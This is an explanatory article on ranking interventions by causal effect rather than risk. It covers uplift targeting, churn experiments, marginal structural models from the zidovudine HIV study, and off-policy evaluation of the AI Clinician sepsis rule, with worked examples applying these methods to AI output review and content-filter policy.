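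The causal forest's estimates were biased but still useful. A difference of 1 point between two students' estimated effects corresponded to a true difference of about 0.76 points. The quarter of students with the highest estimates gained slightly less than the next quarter, though this could be chance. Both quarters were in the half that would get reminders, so their order didn't affect who would get one.

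The simple model did better than the forest because it had less to learn. The chance of renewing is easy to predict, and the model then has to estimate only one more number, the size of the push. This restriction would hurt its performance if effects varied for reasons unrelated to the chance of renewing, and the forest did better when the team simulated data with much more variation of that kind. A hybrid model that used both the predicted chance and the forest's estimate came close to the better of the two in each case. On the real data, it did as well as the simple model or slightly worse.

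Texts cost little to send and showed no sign of doing harm, so a university could remind everyone. Athey and colleagues say that targeting would mostly spare students messages of little use to them. They add that a planner may care more about students with poor prospects, and that knowing which students the reminders fail to help is a starting point for designing something better for them.

### Customers who left because the company called

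Companies that sell subscriptions often predict which customers are about to leave and send them an offer. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) tested this practice with two field experiments. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal notices, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit. Ascarza used the results to model how much the offer changed each customer's chance of leaving.

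Choosing customers by this response, rather than by their risk of leaving, reduced departures by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the prize committee quoted in the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*. In some cases, targeting the riskiest customers increased departures. Grewal explains in *Ascarza's “Retention Futility”* that these comparisons were simulations based on the experiments' data, so neither company ran the two policies side by side.

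Risk can be a poor guide here for several reasons. *In Pursuit of Enhanced Customer Retention Management*, a review of the field by Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues (2017), suggests that the riskiest customers may be so fed up that no offer would keep them. Also, as a customer gets closer to leaving, the risk rises but the chance of keeping them falls, so by the time a customer's risk score is very high, the company may be too late to keep them.

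Risk scores also pick out many people who were never going to leave. The review cites a tournament of prediction models in which the top-scoring tenth of customers were about twice as likely to leave as the average customer. But the average rate of leaving was only about 2%, so around 96% of that top tenth would have stayed anyway. Suppose an offer persuades half of the other 4% to stay. The company keeps two customers per 100 it contacts, but that gain disappears if the offer drives away just over 2% of those who would have stayed.

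There is evidence for this worry. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) reports a trial with about 65,000 customers of a South American mobile phone company, all of whom were spending well above their monthly plan. The company phoned a random 84% of them to recommend a plan that would have saved them money, and offered some free credit for accepting. Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers in this group left, compared with 6.4% of the rest.

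The company could easily have missed this. Only 828 customers chose to accept the offer, and they were probably happier with the company to begin with. Of these, 5.9% left, so an analyst who compared them with the control group would have mistakenly called the campaign a success.

Ascarza and colleagues offer two explanations for the departures. The call may have broken the habit of staying put, since customers who refused the offer still went on to change plans more often than the control group did (8.2% against 6.5%). It may also have drawn attention to how much people were spending, which they think did most harm among customers already at risk of leaving. The results for four groups of about 2,565 customers each give that second idea little support:

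| Spending before the call | Left without a call | Left after a call | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic, slightly above plan | 7.3% | 15.0% | +7.8 |
| Erratic, far above plan | 6.8% | 14.3% | +7.5 |
| Steady, far above plan | 7.5% | 9.3% | +1.8 |
| Steady, slightly above plan | 8.8% | 8.1% | −0.7 |

Without a call, the four groups were about equally likely to leave, given the uncertainty from having only around 400 uncalled people in each. If anything, the group that the call didn't harm was the most likely to leave without one. Ascarza and colleagues identified risky customers partly with a model fitted to everyone in the trial. Since the company had called most of them, some of what looks like prior risk in that model is the effect of the call. A developer would have the same problem if it trained a risk score on conversations its staff were already reviewing.

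### Five trials with confounding added on purpose

The student aid office and the phone company had randomised trials. An agency without one has to choose between predicting risk, which is fairly easy, and estimating effects from ordinary records, where confounding is likely. Sharma and Wilder compared these options using data from five trials. The trials tested large one-off grants to very poor families in India, a job training programme, smaller kindergarten classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for chronic headaches, and a liquorice gargle to prevent sore throats after surgery. The smallest had 236 patients, and the largest had 3,712 pupils with usable records.

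In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to benefit somewhat more on average, but in the job training trial the effect was about the same at every level of risk. The estimates were so uncertain that there was little statistical evidence in any trial that the benefit depended on risk.

To imitate confounded records, Sharma and Wilder deleted people from the trial data so that the treated and untreated groups were no longer comparable. They first estimated an individual effect for each person from that person's own outcome and the outcomes of similar people. They then deleted the *k*% of treated people with the largest estimated effects and the *k*% of untreated people with the smallest, raising *k* in steps to 40%. They used the remaining data to estimate effects and judged the resulting choices against estimates from the full trial. Going by their formula, some of the bias cancels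 out, because both deletions remove people who did better than expected. Removing them from the treated group lowers the estimated effect, while removing them from the untreated group raises it.

When the model had only the features an agency would have, such as age or past income, targeting by estimated effect clearly beat targeting by risk in just one trial, the one on class sizes. That advantage shrank as *k* rose, until the two methods did about equally well. The job training trial showed a similar pattern, but with too much noise to be sure. In the other three trials, the methods were hard to tell apart at any level of confounding, because the model had learned so little about who benefited that confounding could hardly make its targeting worse.

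Sharma and Wilder then simulated a setting in which effects are easy to estimate. They ranked people by a score that included each person's own trial result, which no agency could know in advance. Targeting by effect now beat targeting by risk in all five trials when the data was undamaged. It still did at least as well, and usually better, with damaged data, even when much of the data was missing.

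They also considered planners who would rather help people who are worse off, even at some cost to total benefit. In the simulated setting, such a planner would usually have to give someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as much weight as someone at the 25th for risk-based targeting to be the better choice. With the real features, risk-based targeting was at least as good in the grant and sore throat trials even without extra weight.

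The simulated results are best read as an upper limit, because each person's own outcome went into both the score and the estimate used to judge it. Even if job training helped everyone equally, some trainees would have a lucky year and earn more than expected. The score would rank them first, and the evaluation would count their luck as a benefit of training.

Sharma and Wilder conclude that better prediction is worth some risk of bias, and that large administrative datasets may therefore be more useful for targeting than people thought. That may be right where the data are rich enough to predict effects well. But in the class-size trial, the only one where real features gave a clear advantage, confounding eroded it.

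### When risk and effect rise together

Outcome prediction succeeded at Criteo and failed in the student aid trial. Both results fit the curve for a uniform push, whose effect peaks when the chance of the outcome is near one half. Purchases at Criteo were rare, so nearly everyone's chance of buying was well below one half, where the effect rises with the chance. In the student aid trial, 63% of students missed the deadline without reminders, so the students at highest risk were far above one half, where the effect falls as risk rises.

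This suggests that, as a rule of thumb, risk is a better guide when the bad outcome is rare. The rule failed for the phone company. Leaving was rare there too, so a uniform push towards staying would have helped the riskiest customers most. But the call pushed some customers towards leaving and barely affected others, and their prior risk didn't predict which would happen. The rule also doesn't cover outcomes such as income or test scores, which are amounts rather than chances. For those, an agency needs a trial to find out whether the people at highest risk gain the most.

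### Choosing which AI outputs to review

Harmful outputs are a small share of what most AI systems produce, which is a point in favour of reviewing the riskiest ones first. But a review doesn't give every output the same push. Suppose an output has a chance *r* of being harmful. If it is, another safeguard would stop it with probability *s*, and a reviewer would catch it with probability *c*. The chance that a review prevents harm is then

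*r*(1 − *s*)*c*.

Suppose a developer has three kinds of output waiting for review and time to check only one of them:

| Output | Harmful (*r*) | Stopped anyway (*s*) | Caught by reviewer (*c*) | Harm prevented per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about weapons | 60% | 90% | 90% | 5.4 |
| Long computer programs | 40% | 0% | 10% | 4.0 |
| Answers about drug doses | 20% | 10% | 80% | 14.4 |

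Ranking by risk would send the answers about weapons to reviewers first, although a filter already blocks most of the bad ones. The programs have the next-highest risk, but reviewers rarely find the flaws in them. Reviewing the answers about drug doses prevents the most harm, even though they have the lowest risk.

The ranking also depends on how bad each kind of harm is. If the developer considers one dangerous answer about weapons as bad as three wrong doses, the weapons answers should go first after all (16.2 against 14.4). Companies face a similar question when some customers are worth more than others. Wrongly blocked outputs also matter. When *r* is small, most reviewed outputs are harmless, so even a low rate of mistakes can cancel the benefit.

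A developer can measure *s* by running stored outputs through its other safeguards, and *c* by slipping known bad outputs into the review queue. It could also randomise which outputs get a review, as experimenters can do with an AI agent's actions. In this example, 500 reviewed and 500 unreviewed outputs of each kind would be enough to show that reviews prevent more harm among the answers about doses than among those about weapons. With stored outputs, no user would have to see the ones that slip through. But such a test can't show how people react to being reviewed, and the South American company lost customers because of how they reacted to a phone call.

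## HIV treatment: confounding that reverses the ranking

Sharma and Wilder had to delete people from trial data to imitate confounded records. Medical records are usually already confounded, because doctors give drugs to the patients who seem to need them. In the late 1980s, doctors tended to prescribe zidovudine (AZT), an early HIV drug, to men whose immune systems were failing. Those men died at a higher rate than men who didn't take it, so a simple comparison made the drug appear to increase the risk of death.

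Suppose a clinic has 500 sick patients and 500 healthier ones. Its doctors treat 80% of the sick patients and 20% of the healthier ones. Treatment cuts the death rate from 50% to 40% among the sick patients and from 10% to 8% among the healthier ones.

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, treated | 400 | 160 | 1.25 | 500 | 200 |
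| Healthier, treated | 100 | 8 | 5 | 500 | 40 |
| Sick, untreated | 100 | 50 | 5 | 500 | 250 |
| Healthier, untreated | 400 | 40 | 1.25 | 500 | 50 |

Of the 500 treated patients, 168 die (33.6%), compared with 90 of the 500 untreated (18%), so the treatment appears to nearly double the death rate.

Inverse probability weighting corrects this. It counts each patient as 1/*p* patients, where *p* is the chance that someone in their condition would get the treatment they actually got. A sick patient had a 20% chance of going untreated, so each of the 100 untreated sick patients counts as five, and together they represent all 500 sick patients. After weighting, the death rate is 24% among the treated and 30% among the untreated, which are the rates the clinic would have seen if it had treated everyone or no one, respectively. Treatment therefore lowers the death rate by 6 points, and the crude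 comparison has a differential bias of 21.6 points against it.

### The zidovudine study

The Multicenter AIDS Cohort Study followed gay and bisexual men in four American urban areas and examined them every six months. *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine* (Hernán, Brumback and Robins, 2000) analysed 2,178 of these men, who had HIV but not AIDS at the start and weren't yet on antiretroviral drugs. Over a median follow-up of 69 months, 1,296 of them started zidovudine, and 750 of the 2,178 died. The results are given as the death rate on the drug divided by the death rate off it, so a ratio above 1 means that men died at a higher rate on the drug.

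| Analysis | Ratio of death rates | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.6 | 3.0 to 4.3 |
| Adjusted for health at the start | 2.3 | 1.9 to 2.8 |
| Weighted, using health throughout | 0.7 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

The first two analyses rank going without the drug above taking it, and their confidence intervals are far from 1. The weighted analysis reverses that order, but its interval only narrowly excludes 1, with an unrounded upper limit of 0.96.

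Adjusting for the men's health at the start removed only part of the bias, because their health changed over the following years and their doctors responded. The doctors relied mainly on the CD4 count, which measures the immune cells that HIV destroys. If a man joined with a high count that later fell sharply, he became more likely to start zidovudine and more likely to die, but the data from when he joined did not reflect either increase.

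### Why ordinary adjustment fails

Hernán and colleagues tried to correct for the confounding by adding each man's latest CD4 count and other test results to the regression. This gave a ratio of 0.4, which they explain has no causal meaning. The CD4 count guides later treatment, so the analysis must account for it. But earlier treatment also changes the count, so comparing men with equal counts hides any benefit the drug had by raising them.

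Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, show what this can do to a ranking. They invented a cohort of 15,000 people who face two treatment decisions, with a health check in between. Early treatment cuts the share of people with a warning sign at the check from 60% to 20%. Doctors then mostly treat the people who have the sign. Because the cohort is invented, the true risk of a bad outcome under each of the four possible histories is available for comparison:

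| Treated | True risk | Crude estimate | Ordinary adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither time | 66% | 39% | 59% |
| Second time only | 62% | 74% | 57% |
| First time only | 52% | 51% | 55% |
| Both times | 48% | 51% | 59% |

In the crude estimates, giving no treatment ranks first although it is the worst option, and choosing it leads to a regret of 18 points. With ordinary adjustment, treatment at the first decision only ranks first, which leads to a regret of 4 points, and the best option ranks last by a very small margin.

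Ordinary adjustment goes wrong here because it compares people with the same result at the check and then averages over the whole cohort, 48% of whom had the warning sign. For people treated both times, the risk is 80% with the sign and 40% without it, which averages to 59%. But if everyone got early treatment, only 20% would have the sign, and the average would be 48%, the true value. Weighting also recovers all four true risks.

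A second problem can make even a useless drug look protective. Hernán and colleagues give the example of the red blood cell count, which depends partly on unmeasured stem cells in the bone marrow. Suppose that zidovudine lowers the count, and that weak marrow both lowers it and shortens life. Among men with the same low count, the drug may have caused it in those taking zidovudine, while those not taking it are more likely to have weak marrow. The men on the drug will then tend to live longer even if it has no effect on their survival.

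In the zidovudine study, 0.4 and 0.7 both favour the drug, so someone who needed only the ranking could have used either. Shinozaki and Suzuki's example shows that two values won't always give the same ranking.

### Building the model

A marginal structural model describes the average outcome if everyone followed a given treatment history. The one for zidovudine is

death rate in month *t* = λ₀(*t*) × exp(β₁*a*(*t*) + β₂*V*).

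Here *a*(*t*) is 1 if the history has the man on the drug in month *t* and 0 if not, *V* is his health at the start, and λ₀(*t*) is a baseline rate. The quantity of interest is exp(β₁), the death rate if every man were always on the drug divided by the rate if none ever were. The model is "marginal" because it averages over how the men's health developed later, and "structural" is a term from economics for causal. The model leaves out the later CD4 counts, which enter the analysis only through the weights. A companion paper, *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernán and Brumback, 2000), explains how to construct the weights.

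Hernán and colleagues first estimated each man's probability of starting zidovudine in a given month. They fitted a logistic regression to the 85,116 monthly records of men who hadn't yet started, using each man's latest blood counts, his symptoms, any AIDS-defining illness and his health at the start of the study. Multiplying the probabilities of what he actually did each month gives the probability of his whole treatment history.

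After 24 months, these probabilities ranged from 0.939 to 0.002. Simply inverting them would count one man as 1.06 men and another as 500, and a few unusual men would then dominate the result. The team therefore used stabilised weights:

*SW*(*t*) = ∏ₖ P(*A*ₖ | earlier treatment, *V*) / P(*A*ₖ | earlier treatment, *V*, health up to month *k*),

where *A*ₖ is the man's actual treatment in month *k* and the product runs from the first month to month *t*. The numerator is the same kind of probability as the denominator, but it leaves out everything learned about his health since the start.

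Take a man who stays off the drug for three months while his CD4 count falls. Judging from his health at the start, his chances of staying off it were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. Judging from his latest tests, they were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. His weight is

(0.9/0.9) × (0.8/0.5) × (0.8/0.4) = 3.2.

He is weighted as 3.2 men because most men whose counts fell like his had started the drug, so he has to represent them among the untreated. A man whose health never affected his chance of treatment would have a weight of 1.

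After 24 months, the stabilised weights ranged from 0.14 to 6.67. Stabilising barely changed the estimate (0.74, against 0.76 without it), but the confidence interval without it was 30% wider. The team treated dropping out of the study like another treatment and multiplied each weight by a second one for it, since men who leave may be sicker or healthier than those who stay.

The last step is an ordinary regression on the weighted data. Each of the 143,194 man-months is one record of whether the man died that month, whether he was on zidovudine and how healthy he was at the start. Because each man has many records, the standard errors have to account for the correlation between records from the same man.

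The result also depends on the form of the model, which assumes that men who start the drug stay on it and that only current use matters. A different model could let the effect grow with the total dose. Models of this kind compare treatment plans fixed in advance, such as always or never treating, and are much less suited to rules that adapt to each case.

### What the method assumes

The method requires *consistency*, which means that a man's recorded outcome must be the one he would have had under his recorded treatment. This fails if "on zidovudine" covers very different doses with different effects. The method also requires *no unmeasured confounding*, which means that at each decision the records must include everything that influenced both the treatment and the risk of death. Hernán and colleagues concede that this is never exactly true and can't be tested with the data. The models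 used to estimate the weights must also be correct. For example, a regression that leaves out a sudden fall in CD4 count will give the wrong weights even if the fall is in the records.

*Positivity* requires that every kind of patient had some chance of each treatment. Robins and colleagues show what happens when it fails, using an invented population of 500 in which treatment lowers the risk of the outcome from 64% to 32%. The population has two groups, and when each includes both treated and untreated people, weighting gives the full 32-point difference. They then change the data so that nobody in the larger group gets the treatment. Weighting now gives a difference of 24 points, because the treated people in the smaller group can't represent those in the larger one. The software still produces an estimate, so an analyst who doesn't check the treatment probabilities might never notice the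 problem.

Interpreting an ordinary regression causally requires much the same conditions, apart from positivity. When treatment is repeated, it also requires that earlier treatment not affect later confounders, which was clearly false for zidovudine.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

An analyst can't prove that nothing is missing from the records, but can apply threshold analysis to confounding and ask how strong a missing factor would have to be to overturn the result. One common measure is the E-value. For a ratio of risks *R* above 1, it is

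*E* = *R* + √(*R*(*R* − 1)),

and for a ratio below 1, the analyst uses 1/*R* instead. To account for the whole association, a hidden factor that is linked equally strongly to the treatment and to the outcome would have to multiply the risk of each by at least *E*, over and above the measured factors. Reversing the order would take more than that. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) gives an example from research on smoking and pulmonary fibrosis, where a ratio of 2.13 has an E-value of 3.69.

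Suppose the clinic in the first example hadn't recorded who was sick. The crude ratio of death rates would be 33.6/18, or 1.87, with an E-value of 3.1. Sickness is four times as common among the treated as among the untreated, and it multiplies the risk of death by five, so both associations exceed the E-value. Anyone who knew how the doctors chose whom to treat would have suspected that the crude ranking was wrong.

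For the weighted zidovudine result of 0.74, the formula gives about 2.0. For the upper confidence limit of 0.96, it gives 1.25, so a fairly weak hidden factor could leave the direction of the effect in doubt. For example, men on zidovudine might have had better medical care in general. These figures are rough and slightly too favorable to the study, since the formula is meant for risk ratios from a treatment given once, and about a third of these men died.

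Another approach is to calculate the full range of death rates consistent with the data. In the clinic, 168 treated patients died, but nobody knows how many of the 500 untreated patients would have died with treatment. Between 16.8% and 66.8% of all patients would have died if the clinic had treated everyone, and between 9% and 59% if it had treated no one. For a yes-or-no outcome, such ranges always overlap, so they can't rank the two options without further assumptions. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) covers bounds and sensitivity analysis, and includes a marginal structural model for treatment at repeated visits.

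### A filter that tightens when abuse rises

A developer that tightens its filter whenever abuse rises faces the same problem as the doctors. The level of abuse corresponds to the CD4 count, because it leads the developer to tighten the filter and the tighter filter then changes it. No published study appears to have fitted a marginal structural model to the logs of a deployed AI system, so using one here is a proposal.

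Suppose that each week a developer sets its filter to normal or strict in each of 20 countries, giving 1,000 country-weeks over 50 weeks. The developer usually chooses the strict setting after a surge in abuse.

| Week before | Normal filter: weeks | Harmful answers per 10,000 conversations | Strict filter: weeks | Harmful answers per 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 100 | 40 | 300 | 30 |
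| Calm | 540 | 10 | 60 | 8 |

Weeks with the strict filter average 26.3 harmful answers, compared with 14.7 in weeks with the normal filter, so the strict filter appears to do harm. After weighting, the averages are 16.8 with the strict filter and 22 with the normal one.

This covers only the effect within a week. If attackers give up after a few weeks of failure, a strict filter also makes later surges rarer, and adjusting for last week's abuse would hide that benefit. A marginal structural model could instead relate harmful answers to the number of strict weeks among the last four:

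average harmful answers = β₀ + β₁ × (strict weeks).

The developer would estimate the chance of each week's setting given what staff knew when they chose it. It would then multiply the stabilised weights over the four weeks and fit this line to the weighted data. If β₁ were −2, four strict weeks would prevent 8 harmful answers per 10,000 conversations compared with four normal weeks.

The records would have to include everything that staff reacted to, such as user complaints, news of a new jailbreak or an approaching product launch. The measure of abuse must not come from the filter, because a stricter filter flags more requests even when users behave the same. Consistency would fail if attackers blocked in one country moved to another, because each country's results would then depend on the filter settings in other countries.

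Estimating the weights from conversations would be harder than estimating them from blood tests. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) notes that the recorded context may include raw text, conversation history, retrieved documents and model versions. But a developer has one advantage over a doctor, because many of its systems' decisions are partly random. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes how to log the relevant probabilities or recover them by sampling more responses to the same request. For example, if a model refuses a request in 6 of 20 reruns, the developer can estimate its chance of refusing at roughly 30% without a regression. Rerunning the model can't recover the chance that staff would tighten a filter, but the developer could add some randomness to that decision and log the probabilities.

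Existing studies of AI logs are simpler. *RAW* (2026) estimates how a chatbot's refusal in its first reply affects whether the user writes again. It combines weights with predictions of the outcome, so that either can offset an error in the other, but it considers only one decision per conversation. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) follows AI agents over many tasks, as epidemiologists follow patients. It uses ordinary regression adjustment and acknowledges that unmeasured confounding is still possible.

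### How weighting has performed online

*Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) compared weighting with randomised experiments on four Twitter features, with millions of users in each comparison. Users got each feature by default, and 1% to 10% opted out. The researchers weighted the two groups using 12 characteristics, such as the age of the account and its number of followers.

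For personalised phone notifications, emails and timelines, the weighted estimates suggested that each feature reduced the time people spent on Twitter, but the experiments showed that each increased it. The fourth feature was a filter that hid low-quality notifications. The weighted estimates correctly indicated that the filter led users to block fewer strangers, but overstated the effect by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

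Weighting had made the groups similar on nearly all the recorded characteristics, so the standard check didn't reveal a problem. The problem probably came from factors Twitter hadn't recorded, such as why people opted out. Heavy users may be more likely to change their settings, for example. A developer studying its own filter policy has an advantage, because its staff made the decisions and can write down their reasons. But if users choose their own filter settings, the developer will have the same problem as Twitter.

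The nearest published use of a marginal structural model to the filter example is about phishing, the use of fake emails to steal passwords. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 17 rounds of simulated phishing emails that a university sent to 19,341 staff. Anyone who clicked a link saw a training page. People who had clicked in one round clicked in the next 20% of the time, against 9% for everyone else. The estimated effect of a click, together with the training it triggered, depended heavily on the method:

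| Method | Change in the chance of clicking next time, points |
|---|---|
| Regression comparing each employee only with themselves | −8.8 |
| Regression without either correction | +11.6 |
| Weighting for past behaviour | +9.8 |
| Correction for lasting differences between employees | +1.4 |
| Both corrections | +7.1 |

Only the first method makes the training look successful, and Hydari and colleagues attribute its result to a known bias in short series of repeated measurements. They think the true figure lies between 1.4 and 7.1 points. Weighting alone changed the estimate little, because some people are more prone to click and their recent history captures only part of that tendency. Accounts that abuse a chatbot probably differ in a similar way. *Adjusting for Unmeasured Confounding in Marginal Structural Models with Propensity-Score Fixed Effects* (2021) extends weighting to handle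 such hidden differences, provided they stay constant over time.

Even a perfect correction couldn't have shown whether training after a click worked better than no training, the comparison that matters most to the university. Everyone who clicked saw the training page and nobody else did, so positivity fails. The study could still compare page designs. A click raised the chance of another by 6.2 points when the page had none of the features the team examined, and by 0.1 points when it had an emotional message and an appeal to report suspicious emails. But each round had its own email and its own page, so this ranking is based on only 17 combinations of email and page.

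### When the filter changes for everyone

The developer would have the same problem as the university if it always chose the strict filter after a surge, which in the example would mean all 400 of those weeks. The strict filter's weighted average would still be 16.8 harmful answers, but the normal filter's average would come only from calm weeks and fall to 10, so weighting would rank the worse filter first. The developer could still compare the filters within calm weeks, where the strict one averages 8 harmful answers and the normal one 10, but that comparison isn't reliable evidence about surges, when the choice matters most.

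Rare exceptions may not be enough to correct the ranking. Suppose the developer keeps the normal filter in 5% of surge weeks. Each of those 20 weeks must then count as 20 to represent all 400, so one unusual week could distort the result. Analysts often cap large weights to prevent this. If the developer capped them at 5, the averages would be about 20.6 for the strict filter and 14.3 for the normal one, and the order would be wrong again. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* (Spreafico, 2025) found in simulations of survival studies that even minor shortages of this kind can make estimates unstable and biased, especially when the analyst caps the weights aggressively.

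If the developer switches a new filter on for everyone on 1 March, a user's chance of having it is zero before that date and one afterwards. Reweighting then cannot separate the filter's effect from the effect of a new model released the same week, or of an attack campaign ending around then. The developer can avoid this by introducing the filter in a few countries at a time, in random order, so that on most dates only some countries have it.

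An unplanned delay can provide a comparison. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) examined ChangeMyView, an online debating forum where moderators remove comments that break the rules, sometimes long after the user posted them. It compared users' behavior before and after a removal, and matched each user with another whose comment stayed up slightly longer, to account for changes that would have happened anyway. A developer could make a similar comparison if a filter update reached some accounts a few days before others, as long as the delay was unrelated to how the accounts were being used.

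## Sepsis care: ranking treatment rules from hospital records

The zidovudine study compared treatment plans fixed in advance, but doctors in intensive care check a patient every few hours and adjust the treatment to how the patient is doing. Statisticians use the term "dynamic treatment regime" for a rule that chooses each next treatment based on what the doctor has observed so far.

Murphy (2003), in *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, gives the example of Fast Track, a programme for young children with behavioural problems. Each semester a counsellor scored how well the family was coping, with lower scores indicating greater need. Families that scored 8 or less got 16 home visits in the next semester, those that scored 9 to 16 got eight, and the rest got four. Staff didn't want to give every family 16 visits because they thought too many could make families dependent or drive them away.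 A chatbot developer's monitoring policy can have the same form, such as "warn an account after one flagged conversation, and have staff review it after three".

Robins had studied the effects of such rules since 1986. Murphy added a method for finding the best rule from data, and Robins published another in 2004. Moodie (2007) showed that Murphy's model is a special case of Robins's.

### Working backwards from the last decision

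Suppose patients get one of two first treatments, A or B, and doctors then decide whether to give a follow-up treatment.

| First treatment | Recover with follow-up | Recover without follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% |
| B | 80% | 78% |

Treatment A is better by 10 points if doctors always give the follow-up, and B is better by 8 points if they never give it. So which first treatment is better depends on what doctors do next.

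Backward induction starts with the last decision. After A, the follow-up raises recovery from 70% to 90%, so doctors should give it. They should also give it after B, for a recovery rate of 80%. The analyst then compares the first treatments by the best recovery rate each can lead to, which is 90% for A and 80% for B, so the best rule is A and then the follow-up. With more decisions, the analyst works backward in the same way until reaching the first one.

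Q-learning does the same with data. The analyst fits a regression that predicts the final outcome from a patient's history and last treatment:

Q₂(history, treatment) = average outcome.

The analyst then replaces each patient's actual outcome with the highest value of Q₂ among the treatments available to that patient. A second regression, Q₁, predicts this value from what doctors knew at the first decision. The rule is to choose the treatment with the highest Q at each decision.

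An error about the second decision can therefore lead to the wrong choice of first treatment. Suppose doctors give the follow-up mostly to patients who are doing badly, and the records don't show how badly. Perhaps only 72% of the patients who had A and the follow-up recover. A then appears to be worth 72% and B 80%, so the learned rule starts with B, and the recovery rate is 10 points lower than it would be with A and the follow-up. This could happen even if A had been assigned at random. Any bias of more than 10 points against the follow-up after A is enough to make the rule choose B.

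The ranking also depends on how often doctors carry out the rest of the rule. If they give the follow-up to a share *f* of patients, A leads to a recovery rate of (70 + 20*f*)% and B to (78 + 2*f*)%, so A is better only when *f* is above 44%.

Unbiased estimates can still lead to a biased comparison, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If each of the four recovery rates has a standard error of 5 points, B's estimated value will average about 82%, because its two options are so close that chance often decides which looks better. A's estimated value will still average 90%. The differential bias here is only 2 points, but a rule with many options at each of a dozen decisions has far more chances to pick overestimates.

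Murphy's method needs much the same assumptions as the zidovudine study, including no unmeasured confounding and positivity, but not a full model of how patients develop. It models only the regret of each decision, assuming that all later decisions are optimal.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. They disagree about how much of each to give. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) described a dosing rule that a computer had learned from hospital records.

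The team developed the rule using records of 17,083 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and sorted the patients' measurements at each step into 750 groups, called states. In each state, the rule could choose from 25 combinations of five fluid doses and five vasopressor doses. Its score rose by 100 points for each patient who survived 90 days and fell by 100 for each who died. The team built 500 versions from different random samples of the data, picked the one that scored best on held-back patients by a cautious measure, and tested it on 79,073 stays at 128 other hospitals.

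The rule called for less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in the test hospitals were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and under the rule they would have been on them 30% of the time. The team estimated the value of the doctors' treatment at 56.9 points and the rule's at 84.5. The death rate was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the rule's.

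The size of that advantage was a reason to doubt it. Taken literally, a value of 84.5 means that fewer than one patient in ten would have died, whereas 16.4% actually died in hospital. The team itself reported that all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed.

### How few histories match a new rule

Nobody had treated a patient by the rule. The 84.5 came from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how one decision rule would perform from data collected under another. The team used importance weighting, which extends inverse probability weighting to whole rules. Each patient's outcome gets the weight

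*w* = ∏ₜ P(rule makes choice *t*) / P(doctors make choice *t*),

where choice *t* is what the doctor actually did at step *t*. If the rule always names a single dose, the numerator is 1 when the doctor gave that dose and 0 otherwise, so one disagreement removes the patient from the calculation. Suppose doctors agree with a new rule 70% of the time at each step:

| Decisions per patient | Histories that match throughout | Out of 3,855 patients |
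|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | about 2,700 |
| 5 | 17% | 648 |
| 13 | 1% | 37 |
| 20 | 0.08% | 3 |

Unequal weights reduce the useful data further. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients who would give an estimate of the same precision, usually calculated as (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*². If 36 of the 37 matching patients have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 10, the effective sample size is about 16.

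Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including Komorowski, measured the problem a few months before the AI Clinician appeared, in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). They learned a similar rule from the same Boston database, also with 750 states and 25 options, and counted how many test patients had a weight above zero.

| | Patients | Average stay in four-hour steps |
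|---|---|---|
| All test patients | 3,855 | 13 |
| Matched the learned rule | 25 | 3.7 |
| Matched the doctors' most common choice in each state | 167 | 6 |

Even for a rule that copies what doctors usually do, only 4% of the patients remain in the analysis. These patients are unusual because they tend to have spent less time in intensive care, which gave their doctors fewer chances to disagree with the rule.

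Komorowski and colleagues had tried to avoid discarding patients by softening their rule for evaluation, so that it gave the recommended dose 99% of the time and spread the other 1% over the remaining options. No patient then has a weight of exactly zero. But each of the other doses has a probability of only about 0.0004, so a patient who received one of them even once still usually has hardly any influence.

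### When doing nothing looks best

The AI Clinician's team also evaluated two rules that no doctor would want, one that chose doses at random and one that never gave either drug. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that never giving drugs scored higher than the doctors did in most of the 500 versions. They argued that patients who die despite good care count against the doctors but drop out of the evaluation of any rule that would have treated them differently.

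Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the rule of giving no drugs is scored only on patients who received none, and these are the healthiest. Their own rule gives more vasopressor than doctors do, so they said the same bias can't explain its score. This fairly answers the charge that their rule simply avoids treatment. But they concede that the estimator can rank a plainly bad rule above the doctors' decisions, and they don't establish that the patients whose treatment matched the learned rule were as sick as the rest.

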